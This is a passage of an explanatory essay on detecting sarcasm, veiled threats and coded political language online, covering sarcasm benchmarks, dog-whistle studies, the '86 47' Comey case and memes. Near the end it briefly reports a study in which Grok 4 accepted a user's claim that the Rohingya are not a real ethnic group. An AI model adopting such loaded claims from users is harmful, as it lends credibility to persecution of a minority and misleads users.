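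Some remarks have no clue to sarcasm in their wording. Kolchinski and Potts (2018) point out in *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* that "Great idea!" may be praise or scorn depending on the idea. A reader therefore needs to see the comment that the remark answers. Yet when Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, gave three small language models the preceding context as well as the reply, F1 generally rose by only 0.01 to 0.03. They simply joined the two texts, which may not be the best way to use context.

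Models recognise sarcasm better when they have information about the commenter. Kolchinski and Potts gave a neural network the number of sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments each person had in the training data. On r/politics, Reddit's forum for US politics, macro-F1 rose from 0.743 to 0.776 when half the comments were sarcastic, and from 0.587 to 0.647 in a more realistic sample where only 3% were. One commenter sarcastically welcomed the prospect of Trump restoring well-paid jobs that need little education. The network estimated the probability of sarcasm at 0.45 from the text alone and 0.68 with the commenter's counts added. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling*, also use people's past posts to identify sarcasm in Chinese comments.

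A stranger who replies to a county clerk may have no record of past comments. An author's history can also mislead a model, because a model that has learned that someone always jokes will be slow to detect a serious comment from them.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Researchers have two main ways to decide whether a training example is sarcastic. They can identify intended sarcasm by asking the author or relying on a tag the author added, such as the "/s" that Reddit users put after a sarcastic comment. They can identify perceived sarcasm by asking other people to judge the text.

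Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, measured how far the sarcasm writers intend differs from the sarcasm readers perceive. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had posted. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it plainly. Three other people then judged each tweet in a test set of 459, and Oprea and Magdy took the majority view.

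| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author intended sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author intended none | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they took as sarcastic were sincere. Their F1 against the tweet authors' labels was 0.616. The best of seven models scored 0.364, although models of the same kinds had reached up to 0.874 on older datasets. Its score was only slightly above the 0.32 that a program would get by calling every tweet sarcastic.

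The writers' labels may not explain all of that drop, because the tweets were also different and sarcasm was rarer among them than in several of the older sets. Jang and Frassinelli separated these effects by collecting labels from both writers and outsiders for the same texts. They asked people to respond to invented situations involving a friend or colleague, then had the writers and several outsiders rate how sarcastic each of the 7,040 responses was. Models trained and tested on the outsiders' labels scored 0.69 to 0.70, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for the writers' own labels. Intended sarcasm seems harder to detect, but only by a few points, so most of the larger drops in the literature probably come from differences in the material.

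The choice of label also determines whether a detector can help judge how the clerk will take a message (perceived sarcasm) or the writer's state of mind (intended sarcasm). *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that adding authors' past tweets to a detector helped it predict the sarcasm they intended but not the sarcasm outsiders perceived.

### How well people convey tone in writing

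Writers tend not to notice when their text fails to convey their tone. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Kruger, Epley and colleagues had students send each other serious and sarcastic statements by email or by voice. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78% of the time in both cases. Listeners recognised it 73% of the time, but people reading the emails did so only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Kruger and colleagues attributed the overconfidence to egocentrism, since writers know the tone they have in mind and find it hard to imagine the message without it. Someone who jokes about visiting an election official's house may therefore believe that no one could take it seriously.

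Poe's law, an internet adage from a 2005 forum argument about creationism, holds that without a smiley or some other clear sign of humour, some readers will mistake a parody of an extreme view for the real thing. This is folk wisdom, but the 26 sarcastic tweets that Oprea and Magdy's readers took at face value fit it well. Readers also make the opposite mistake. If a sincere opinion is extreme enough, those who don't share it may assume that the writer is joking.

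Readers' backgrounds also affect how they judge sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy describe an experiment by Joshi and colleagues in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already judged for sarcasm. The Indians disagreed with the Americans, and with one another, more than the Americans disagreed among themselves. Context would resolve some of these disagreements. In an earlier study that Kolchinski and Potts cite, people judging Reddit comments needed more information, such as the author's history or the forum's customs, about 30% of the time.

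### The political Reddit test

The most useful public test of political sarcasm comes from the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus (SARC), which Khodak and colleagues built. It contains 533 million comments, about 1.3 million of them tagged "/s" for sarcasm. They kept only commenters who had already shown they knew the tag, and excluded replies to sarcastic comments because people who join in with someone else's sarcasm rarely mark their own.

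In a manual check, about 1% of the comments tagged "/s" were not sarcastic, and 2% of the untagged ones clearly were. Since only 0.25% of all comments carry the tag, this suggests roughly eight untagged sarcastic comments for every tagged one. The tagged comments are also unusual because, as Kolchinski and Potts note, people tend to add "/s" when they fear that readers will miss the sarcasm.

For pol-bal, the political part of the test, Khodak and colleagues took pairs of replies to the same r/politics comment, one tagged as sarcastic and one not. Five people who knew the politics saw the conversation and chose the sarcastic reply in each of 100 pairs. They were right 83% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 85%. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 76.5%.

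In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) later ran GPT and Llama models on the same comments. They gave the model one reply at a time with its thread and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the reply was sarcastic. They also fine-tuned several models, training them further on labelled examples from the same forum. Half the test replies were sarcastic, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

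| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 0.500 | 0.776 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.578 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.701 | not available at the time |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | rarely gave a usable answer | 0.810 |
| Llama-2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.509 (chat version) | 0.835 |

GPT-4's accuracy was 0.70 across sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments combined. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don’t you get it?!* (2026), an article about this research, wrongly describes this as identifying about 70% of the sarcastic comments. Together with the model's F1 of 0.748, the accuracy implies that GPT-4 found about 89% of the sarcastic replies but also labelled about 49% of the others sarcastic. Some of those others were presumably untagged sarcasm, but it is unlikely that half of them were. The fine-tuned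 Llama's errors were far more balanced. By the same calculation, it found 83% of the sarcastic replies and wrongly labelled 16% of the rest as sarcastic.

Llama scored 0.835 and the human average was 83%, but the people had an easier task. They chose between two replies and could compare them, while the models judged each reply alone. Under a standard statistical model of such judgements, a person who picks correctly from pairs 83% of the time would classify single replies correctly only about 75% of the time. By that estimate, the tuned Llama did better than the five volunteers, though it was the best of 216 tuned versions and had learned from thousands of labelled r/politics comments, which the volunteers had not. Much of what it learned from fine-tuning may be how r/politics users write when they add "/s". According to the university's article, fine-tuning also made the models less effective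 at other kinds of request.

One of Llama's remaining errors was to label the reply "Cause the whole system is rigged" as sarcastic. Gole and Miranskyy point out that without broader context the line would look like mockery of people who believe in rigged elections, but that many people sincerely held this belief around the 2016 US election. People who threaten election clerks often hold it too, so a detector that treats it as parody is likely to misjudge their threats.

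### From near-perfect scores to chance

*Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection* (Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, 2025) reported much higher scores on constructed stories. The researchers wrote 56 short social scenes in two versions that ended with the same remark. The events differed, sometimes by a single word such as "slowly" or "quickly", so that the remark was sincere in one version and sarcastic in the other. On the sarcasm questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3%, human participants 91.5% and GPT-4 84.8%. The gap between o3 and the human participants was about four answers out of 224. The participants were few and were not native speakers, and Tamás and colleagues say the results don't show that o3 outperforms humans.

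In *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh found that models detected synthetic sarcasm almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on sarcasm that people had produced naturally. They attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an accidental feature of the test. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable, word by word, than human writing, and the models had learned to rely on that pattern instead of on what the speaker meant.

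These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the paired stories, the closing remark is identical in both versions, so a model has to judge sarcasm from the events rather than the style. The stories also supply every relevant event, which is the main way they differ from political comments. Someone replying on a clerk's page won't mention that they have been sending her angry messages for a week, or that they are an old friend of hers. The result for o3 therefore probably reflects an ability to reason about sarcasm when the facts are available, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle posts where they are missing.

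Models usually do better than chance on real comments. GPT-4, for example, scored 70% on the Reddit test. But real data also contains shortcuts. In Sarcasm Corpus V2, a set of posts from online debate sites, sarcastic posts average 41.6 words and other posts average 55.8. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) identifies such differences in length as a possible confound, since a model could gain points by labelling short posts as sarcastic. When Jang and Frassinelli trained the RoBERTa model on this corpus, it scored 0.80 on held-out debate posts but between 0.39 and 0.54 on other sarcasm datasets.

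Newer models have made progress. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that eleven large language models did worse overall than smaller models trained specifically on sarcasm, and that asking them to reason step by step was less effective than showing them examples. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on a well-known set of ironic tweets from 2018 was 0.765. In *Sentiment Analysis Benchmark Testing* (June 2026), Arslan gave ten current models the first 200 test tweets from TweetEval, a benchmark that takes its irony tweets from the same set. Four, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an F1 of 0.91, and the weakest, Minimax M2.7, reached 0.82. The prompts contained no worked examples.

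The two evaluations calculated F1 differently and used different numbers of tweets, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The answers have also been public for years, and Arslan acknowledges that the models may have seen them in training. More importantly, the people who built the 2018 set collected tweets with hashtags such as "#irony" and "#not" and had annotators check them. The people who posted these tweets wanted readers to notice the irony. On offensive language, where borderline cases depend more on context, the same ten models scored only 0.65 to 0.75.

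Scores also depend on the variety of English in the test. In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) tested Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 150 sarcastic texts from each of three varieties. With a plain prompt, it recognised 97% of the American examples, 70% of the Australian and 59% of the Indian. A prompt that led it through five steps of interpretation raised these scores to 100%, 94% and 91%. Because every text was sarcastic, a program that always answered "sarcastic" would have scored 100%. The longer prompt may have improved the model's understanding or just made it more likely to answer "sarcastic".

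### Four readings of one threat

Suppose someone replies to an election clerk, "Keep finding ballots and some of us will come by your house to help you count lol." If the writer believes the clerk is inventing votes and wants to scare her into stopping, the message is a sincere threat and the "lol" is a sneer.

Now suppose the writer is a friend from her bowling league who has watched the count drag on for two days. He means that she looks tired and the county is counting slowly, and he expects her to laugh. She probably will if she recognises his name.

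A more cautious writer who wants to frighten her might add the "lol" so that he can tell a moderator or a judge that she can't take a joke. His message is as much a threat as the sneering one, and under *Counterman* this excuse would fail if prosecutors proved he knew how she was likely to take it.

The writer could also be a supporter of the clerk, imitating several similar messages she has received to make their senders look ridiculous. People who have followed the thread would understand the parody, but someone who sees only this reply may report it.

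A perfect sarcasm detector would give all four comments a high score, because none of the writers is really offering to help count ballots. The sincere threat also relies on this false offer. Sarcasm and veiled threats both depend on a gap between the literal meaning and what the writer means, so a comment with a high sarcasm score can still be a serious threat, and the high score may even be a sign of one.

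This is why a sarcasm score can't simply cancel a threat score. The probability that a message is serious has two parts:

P(serious) = P(serious | sarcastic) × P(sarcastic) + P(serious | not sarcastic) × P(not sarcastic)

Suppose a detector gives a message a 0.8 probability of being sarcastic, and the message would have a 0.9 probability of being serious if it weren't sarcastic. Under a rule that treats no sarcastic threat as serious, the probability that the message is serious is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If three in ten sarcastic messages of this kind are serious, the probability is 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. The numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on how often sarcastic threats are serious. The sarcasm datasets described above don't measure this, because their labels record only whether a text is sarcastic.

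Identifying the type of sarcasm in a message might help, but models do this poorly. Xiong, Gao and Jeong (2025), in *Sarc7*, asked five large language models to sort sarcastic lines into seven types, such as "deadpan", "polite" and "raging", and the best macro-F1 was 0.37. Violent wording may itself also raise the sarcasm score. Jang and Frassinelli found that angry language helped a model trained on debate posts recognise sarcasm in those posts, and their word list for measuring anger includes "kill".

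Each type of error harms a different person. If a platform discards a sincere threat as a joke, the clerk gets no warning or help, and the sender learns that adding "lol" gets a threat past the detector. As a rough estimate, if GPT-4 misjudged threats as often as it misjudged ordinary political comments in the Reddit test, a rule that discarded threats labelled sarcastic would throw out about half of the sincere ones. If the detector misses a joke, the friend from the bowling league may lose his account or have to explain himself to a police officer. Flagging the parody punishes someone for defending the clerk and may remove a reply she was glad to see.

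A more sensible design would keep the two scores separate and send messages that score high on both to a person who can see the thread. Models can also ask for context. Singh and colleagues gave Gemma that option, and with the plain prompt it asked for context on 43 of the 150 Indian examples. Asking is often the right response to a message such as the reply to the clerk.

### No test for ironic threats

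No public benchmark appears to test whether a model can tell a joking threat of violence from a serious one. ThreatCore labels threats but not irony, and the sarcasm datasets don't label threats. The closest benchmark is *Harm or Humor* (2026), a collection of jokes in text, images and video. It classes a joke as harmful if the joke uses a sensitive theme, such as violence or religion, to demean or target someone, and as safe otherwise. Everything in it was intended as a joke, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to recognise a sincere threat.

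The usual labelling methods would not produce such a benchmark. Reddit users have little reason to lie when they add "/s", but someone who has threatened an official may well claim it was a joke, so authors' own labels are least reliable for the deniable threats that matter most. Readers' labels record only how readers interpreted the message. Court and police files might help, because investigators sometimes establish what a sender did before and after writing, but those files would contain few jokes that nobody reported.

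## Coded phrases and in-group jokes

Suppose the reply to the county clerk gets laughs in a local Facebook group whose members think the count is crooked. They begin to post "happy to help count" under any news about her. Within the group, the phrase means turning up at her house, though most members just enjoy the joke. Anyone else in the county would take it for an offer to volunteer. The phrase has become a coded phrase, an expression that seems harmless to outsiders but has an extra meaning for one group.

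A detector can miss a coded threat or flag an innocent use of the same phrase. If its developers trained it before the joke spread, or if outsiders labelled its training examples, it will classify the group's posts as harmless. If someone then adds the phrase to a list of known threats, it will flag retired teachers who want to work at the polls. The phrase's meaning may also change again once the local paper explains the joke. The clerk's friends may use the phrase to mock the group, and the group may switch to a different one.

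### How a phrase gets a second meaning

Researchers call coded phrases in politics dog whistles. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a speech that calls for an end to the "cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners hear a complaint about worldly elites. Antisemites may hear a reference to Jews, and to them the speaker seems to be a fellow antisemite. Both groups hear the same words, so the words alone can't show which meaning the speaker intended. Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, rated this kind of coded wording as far less toxic than open abuse.

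Three American University researchers explain in Religion Unplugged's *Uncovering Coded Antisemitism Online Takes Both Humans And AI* that new antisemitic terms tend to start with a few influential people online, and that some soon disappear while others, such as "cultural Marxism", pass into wider use. Once a term has spread, many of the people who use it presumably know nothing about its origin, and a detector that learned the original meaning will misclassify their posts.

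The American University team started with 46 terms from a published glossary, and trained researchers found 24 more. The team has also built a program to find unlisted terms. It picks out words that are prominent in a post but rare on the platform, then checks whether the words around them resemble those around known antisemitic terms. It may also flag terms that people use when they discuss or criticise antisemitism, because the surrounding words would be similar.

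### The "86 47" post

A well-documented dispute over a coded political phrase began on 15 May 2025, when the former FBI director James Comey noticed shells arranged to form "8647" while walking on a North Carolina beach with his wife, Patrice. Parloff (2026), in *The FBI proved Comey's innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway*, reconstructs the events from court filings. Comey told investigators that he first took the number for an address and then realised it was a political message. The "47" stood for Donald Trump, and Patrice Comey, who had been a waitress, knew "86" as restaurant slang for being out of something or getting rid of it. She sent her husband a Google result with much the same definition. Two minutes later he posted a photo of the shells on Instagram with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk."

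Some conservatives called Comey's post an incitement to kill the president. Comey deleted it that evening and wrote that he had not realised some people associated the numbers with violence. Trump told Fox News the next morning that "a child knows what that meant" and that it meant assassination.

The slang term "86" has a violent sense, but it is uncommon. Two slang dictionaries record it as meaning "kill". Investigators also found this sense in a 2021 crime novel by James Ellroy, in a 1990 article about a white supremacist's trial, and in a 1991 newspaper interview with an Army specialist, who used it for "killed in action". Merriam-Webster leaves this sense out and gives the hospitality meanings. Applied to a president, "86" in the sense of "get rid of" can mean voting him out, impeaching him or killing him.

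At 10:33 on the morning after the post, the Secret Service told its agents to treat "8647" as possible "coded threat language" for killing the president. It withdrew the order at 11:12 that night. A senior official wrote that agents "can't, nor should be expected to document all of these references". Agents would again act only when someone used the numbers while inciting violence or added threatening language.

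The official had good reason to worry about the volume. Comey's lawyers later subpoenaed Amazon and learned that sellers had offered more than 200,000 products bearing "8645", "8646" or "8647" between January 2017 and the day of the post. The slogans cover both Trump presidencies and Joe Biden's. Amazon's records custodian reported no inquiries or complaints from law enforcement about the products. If developers had used the morning's order as a labelling rule, their detector would have flagged a photo of anyone in one of those T-shirts. By midnight those labels would have been wrong, although the public was using the phrase just as it had the day before.

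People also learned the violent meaning of "86" from the dispute. Rudy Giuliani, who prosecuted the heads of New York's Mafia families in the 1980s, claimed on his podcast that "86" had come up in Mafia cases as a word for killing. In an interview the same day, he admitted that he had not known this meaning until "my boys told me", and that he would have taken the shells for a licence plate or a PIN.

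Within hours of the post, an acquaintance of the Comeys, whom the defence calls Person-1, texted Patrice that "86 47" was a call for violence. In a recorded interview six days later, Person-1 said their first thought had been of a restaurant running out of a dish. They then reasoned that Trump's opponents had no realistic peaceful way to remove him, since impeachment was out of reach, so the message had to be violent. They also cited Giuliani's podcast, but it came out the night before the interview, so it can't explain their text to Patrice.

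These accounts show why it matters when a phrase was labeled. Annotators who saw "86 47" in April 2025 would probably have marked it as a political slogan, and many would have had to look it up. A month later, they would have heard the president call it a death threat. A model trained on their later labels would learn the public reaction to Comey's post and might then classify a T-shirt slogan from 2018 based on that reaction.

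### The investigation

In May 2025 a federal prosecutor in North Carolina told the Secret Service that he had "been ordered to open this case". Investigators then spent months trying to show that "86" was Mafia slang for killing and that Comey had come across the term while prosecuting the Gambino crime family. A search of the FBI's main case database was inconclusive. They found nothing relevant in the Gambino case file or in the 36 trial transcripts they had searched by 27 April 2026. A grand jury indicted Comey the next day.

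Investigators continued their inquiries after the indictment, putting questions to AI tools including ChatGPT and Google AI. The defence filings reproduce some of the answers. When investigators asked one tool whether "86" had ever meant "to kill", its answer was yes, but with the caveat that this was far from the most common use and that the main meanings were the restaurant and bar ones. The tool also classed as an urban legend a story Trump had repeated, that the term comes from mobsters burying bodies "8 miles out and 6 feet under".

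Asking whether a slang term has ever meant "kill" is of little use, even if the answer seems sound, because almost any slang word for getting rid of something has had that meaning somewhere. To assess Comey's post, investigators needed to know how likely the violent sense was in a holiday photo that a retired official had shared with the general public. A platform can make the same mistake by asking a model whether a phrase could be a threat.

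They also consulted Salvatore Gravano, a former Gambino underboss who had admitted involvement in 19 murders. He said that "86" generally meant "get rid of" and that to him, as a gangster, it meant "kill". He added that they would have trouble finding the term in FBI files, because mobsters avoided such language in front of law enforcement. His point is reasonable and applies to any secret code, since a group that hides its vocabulary well will leave few records of it.

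John Gleeson, a former federal judge who had prosecuted the Gambino boss John Gotti, offered better evidence on this point. His prosecutions relied on hidden microphones in the clubs where mobsters met, and he had listened to many hours of their conversations. In a declaration for the defence, he said that their usual word for killing was "whack" and that he had never heard any of them use "86" for anything. He called the theory "preposterous". Gravano had himself recommended Gleeson to the investigators as an expert.

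The Mafia theory would have been weak even if Gravano's recollection were right. A coded phrase works when the speaker and the audience share the code, and a meaning known only inside the Gambino family would have conveyed nothing to Comey's Instagram followers.

### The arguments in court

The indictment accuses Comey of knowingly and willfully threatening to kill or injure the president and of transmitting that threat across state lines. The prosecution can make its case without relying on a link to organised crime. The post referred to one identifiable man. Some people read it as violent within hours, and Person-1 supported that reading on the grounds that nobody could expect Congress to remove Trump. Comey had led the FBI and spent much of his life around criminal cases, so a jury might infer that he knew how people would interpret the message. The law does not require that he meant to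 carry out a threat. He deleted the post and apologised, which could indicate either an innocent mistake or an attempt to give himself an excuse.

The defence argues that "no reasonable observer" would take "86 47" to connote violence, given the dictionary meanings and the cheerful caption. It adds that even someone who did see violence in the phrase would have no reason to think Comey was promising to commit it, a point the public argument often missed. At worst, the post would be a wish or a call for others to act. Comey's state of mind is a further obstacle for the prosecution. The last explanation of "86" he is known to have received before posting was a search result about restaurants, and Parloff points out that both of these offences require more than recklessness, the constitutional minimum for a true threat.

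Parloff wants prosecutors to drop the case, and much of his evidence comes from defence filings, so the prosecution's evidence may look stronger at trial than in his account. On the public record, however, the defence has a much better argument. The prosecution's most plausible claim is that some viewers saw a violent meaning, but that doesn't establish that Comey intended one.

The court has not yet tested either side's argument at trial. In September 2026 Judge Louise Flanagan moved the arraignment to January 2027 at Comey's request, according to Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026). She said four defence motions were ready for decision, including one to dismiss for lack of a true threat and another to dismiss for vindictive and selective prosecution. Bower, Columbus and Roberts (2026), in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, call the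 prosecution's case comical but think it "may well go to trial". On 30 October, ABC News reported that Comey's next appearance in the case was still due in January (*Attorneys for James Comey return to court to fight DOJ's efforts*, 2026). By then prosecutors were pursuing him over unrelated allegations about classified information, their third known attempt to charge him in 13 months.

### Separating coded from ordinary uses

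Language models have become better at working out whether a phrase has its coded or its ordinary meaning, which is what investigators in the Comey case tried to do. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested four models from that period on 100 sentences. Fifty contained a dog whistle, 25 used a dog-whistle word innocently and 25 contained no such word. The models had to say whether each sentence contained a dog whistle, pick out the phrase and explain what it meant.

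Without worked examples, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a sentence contained a coded phrase 85% of the time, and Gemini reached 87% with a few examples. The models were less accurate at defining the phrases, and the best score, again Gemini's, was 73.5%. Kruk and colleagues also gave the sentences to 62 paid online workers, who were right about whether a coded phrase was present 67% of the time. They chose the correct definition only 47% of the time, although they picked from seven options and the models had to write their own. Developers often use such workers to label training data. If the workers miss a third of the answers on a balanced test, a classifier trained on their labels will learn many of their mistakes.

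Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier. They gave a model a phrase, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the phrase, and asked which sentences used the coded sense. They ran the same request several times and kept only the answers that never changed. GPT-4 reached 96.2% precision with this method, but recall was lower because the method discards every sentence for which the model's answer changes between runs.

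They used this method to build the Silent Signals dataset. A keyword search of Reddit comments and of speeches in Congress since 1900 found about seven million passages containing a possible dog whistle. In a random sample of more than 100,000 of these, GPT-4 consistently marked 16,550 as coded. The rest included uncertain cases as well as ordinary ones, but the result suggests that keywords alone would have been a poor guide to coded use.

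When Kruk and colleagues checked 400 of the 16,550 examples by hand, precision was 85.3%. Some of the errors involved terms whose meanings had shifted. Their glossary defined "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, but some Reddit users were applying it to liberals. Precision rises to 89.4% if such uses count as coded. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. Representative Cynthia McKinney, for example, had warned in 2001 that Muslims feared the US campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam.

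This method would not have settled the argument about Comey, because it needs someone to supply the coded meaning in advance, and people disagreed about what "86 47" meant. If the prompt stated that "86" is code for "kill", a model could probably separate political posts from restaurant menus with high precision, but it would then count every political post containing "86" as a death threat. To avoid this, the prompt would have to offer "remove from office" as another possible meaning.

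*Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) is about finding new dog whistles. One of its prompts gives a model a definition of dog whistles and a post, and tells it to answer yes or no without explanation. Such answers are easy to collect across millions of posts, but a moderator can't tell from them which phrase the model based its answer on or how it interpreted that phrase.

### The language of extremist forums

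Some groups use so much private vocabulary that outsiders can hardly follow their conversations. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and a forum for incels, men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships and often blame women for it. They used a statistical method to pick out 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Doctoral researchers who study these groups then judged whether someone's use of each word would make them more likely to think that person belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from the incel forum and 399 from Stormfront.

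The best model, Llama 3.3, identified these words with an F1 of 0.80 for the incel forum and 0.64 for Stormfront. Users of the incel forum attach a few word parts to almost anything, and without the words formed this way, the incel score falls to 0.71.

Context made a much larger difference when Llama had to define the words. Given only a definition of in-group language, it defined 45% of the incel terms correctly. With full instructions and ten posts that used the term, it defined 90% correctly, and about 74% of Stormfront's terms, which rely more on acronyms and symbols. A platform could easily supply such posts if it collected them recently and from the right community. The posts can still mislead the model, though. For one term that refers to a transphobic meme, all ten examples happened to be about real helicopters.

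Some of the mistakes would matter greatly in threat detection. Incels have a phrase for committing mass murder of women, based on the initials of a man who did so. Llama translated it in one post as "experiencing extreme emotional distress or rage". A moderator who relied on that translation might offer the writer a helpline number and never consider whether he was praising or planning an attack.

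A detector can just as easily make the opposite mistake and flag a harmless post, because the experts' labels record group membership, not danger. Another post in the collection uses several incel words to advise readers to exercise and look after their health, and a detector that treated in-group vocabulary as a warning sign would flag it. De Kock and colleagues suggest that members of the incel forum use its language more to show that they belong than to hide their meaning from outsiders.

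Training a model on a group's own posts also helps it judge how urgently a post needs intervention. De Kock and colleagues trained a small multilingual model further on text from both forums, then tested how well it rated this urgency on a five-point scale from no action to urgent action. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.646 to 0.690 in the best version. The test posts came mainly from jihadist and far-right sources, so what the model learned carried over to some extent between movements. Developers usually filter toxic text out of training data to stop models from producing it, and de Kock and colleagues argue that this leaves the models less able to understand it.

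### Newer models and disguised wording

People also disguise words to get past a platform's filters, whether or not they belong to a close-knit group. They may change the spelling, use a similar-sounding word, replace letters with symbols, describe a thing without naming it, or give an ordinary expression a new meaning. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted these methods into eleven types. They tested whether a description of the types would help three recent models recognise disguised wording in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, mostly from spring 2026, and in 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. The table gives the share of texts that each model classified correctly.

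| Model | English posts, plain prompt | English posts, with the eleven types | Chinese reviews, plain prompt | Chinese reviews, with the eleven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.583 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.832 | 0.719 | 0.807 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.798 | 0.828 | 0.549 | 0.629 |

Classifiers that relied on words or letter sequences scored about 0.68 on the English posts, so the models are clearly better. But about 45% of those posts contained disguised wording, far more than in an ordinary feed, because Firoozfar and colleagues had searched for likely examples. They also tested whether the models could identify the disguised expressions, and the best model found only 66% of them, even with the longer prompt.

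GPT-5.4 recognised some disguises much better than others. It recognised 80% of the posts containing altered spellings with the plain prompt and 94% with the longer one. For ordinary expressions that a group had given a new meaning, it recognised 56% and 71%. "Happy to help count" belongs to this harder type because its spelling and grammar look normal. "86 47" combines an expression of that type with a number that stands for a person. About 15% of the expressions in the study combined methods in a similar way.

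Firoozfar and colleagues warn that their results can't justify automatic enforcement, because no one can tell from disguised wording alone why someone used it. Many people write in code to discuss sex, drugs or their own mental health without a platform hiding the post. Marginalised groups may do so to protect themselves. People who disguise threats use the same methods, so a platform still has to work out what the hidden message says and whom it concerns.

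Two other tests suggest that the choice of model matters as much as the prompt. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) studied coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while the small Qwen2.5 model had the highest precision. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when users employ coded language or ethnic slurs about a conflict. The best models never failed, but Grok 4, which is built into X, failed in 60% of the scenarios. In one, it accepted a user's claim that the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, were not a real ethnic group. Grok may still have detected the coded meaning, since a model can correctly interpret a loaded term and then adopt it.

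### Memes

Every text-based system described so far would have failed on Comey's post, because the disputed message was in the photograph and the only text was a caption about a shell formation. A detector would have had to read digits made of shells, recognise "47" as a reference to a president, choose among the senses of "86", and decide how the breezy caption affected the meaning. Silent Signals and *IYKYK* contain only text. Firoozfar and colleagues collected TikTok captions without the videos, and acknowledge that their results do not cover images or sound.

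The joke in a meme usually depends on the picture and the words together. If someone posts a photo of a clerk's house with the caption "Lovely garden", neither part is threatening on its own, but together they show her that a stranger knows where she lives. The same caption under a photo of a public park is just a compliment.

Researchers at Facebook used this feature of memes to design a well-known test, the Hateful Memes Challenge, in 2020. For many of the hateful memes, they made a harmless version by changing either the picture or the caption. A program that looked only at the part the two versions shared would classify both the same way and get one wrong. People classified about 85% of the memes correctly, and the best program at the time about 65%. Models have become far better at interpreting images since then, so the gap is weak evidence about today's systems. The test also concerns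 hatred of groups, so a model could do very well on it and still fail to flag the photo of the clerk's house, which expresses no hatred of anyone.

Memes also make it harder to establish whose intention counts. People share them, change the captions and post them in places the maker didn't anticipate. Comey says he came across the shells and photographed them. If so, whoever arranged them may have meant something he didn't. A platform that stores a digital fingerprint of a threatening image can find copies of it, but these include the ones journalists and the target post to expose it.

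### Humour as cover

A coded joke gives its author two ways to deny a threat. If a member of a Facebook group posts the group's coded phrase "happy to help count" on a clerk's page, he can say he was offering to volunteer. If she uses the group's earlier posts to show what the phrase means, he can say everybody in the group was joking. Most of the other members were joking, so they can truthfully back him up.

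Some extremists use humour strategically to obscure whether they are serious. In 2017 HuffPost published a leaked style guide from the neo-Nazi website the Daily Stormer. It told contributors that outsiders should not be able to tell whether they were joking, and it described the joking tone as a ploy. Such humour attracts people who would be put off by a plain statement of the same views, and it makes critics look humourless. It can also give a member who is serious about violence an audience that laughs when he describes it. The man who murdered 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 had used both open slurs and a mocking coded term for Jews on the social network Gab.

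The usual reply is that most dark jokes are only jokes. People make them to shock, to cope with fear or to show that they belong, and violence is so much rarer than jokes about it that very few jokers can be planning any. The Pittsburgh case does not contradict this. One murderer used a coded term, but judging whether the term is a useful warning sign also requires knowing how many people used it and harmed nobody. Sales of "86" T-shirts also support the reply, since the buyers evidently regarded the slogan as ordinary political merchandise.

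Critics can also object that the deniability argument is hard to disprove. If a denial counts as a sign of bad faith, an innocent person cannot clear themselves. Comey explained that he had meant nothing violent, but anyone convinced of his guilt could treat that as what a guilty man would write. The Daily Stormer's guide is good evidence about its own contributors because it states their purpose. Without comparable evidence, such as private messages in which members explain what they mean, a moderator has to guess their intent.

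The two sides are partly arguing about different dangers. The reply is convincing about who will attack someone, but much less so as an answer to a complaint about intimidation. If forty strangers post "happy to help count" on the clerk's page, she can't tell whether they are all joking, and she may well spend the night somewhere else.

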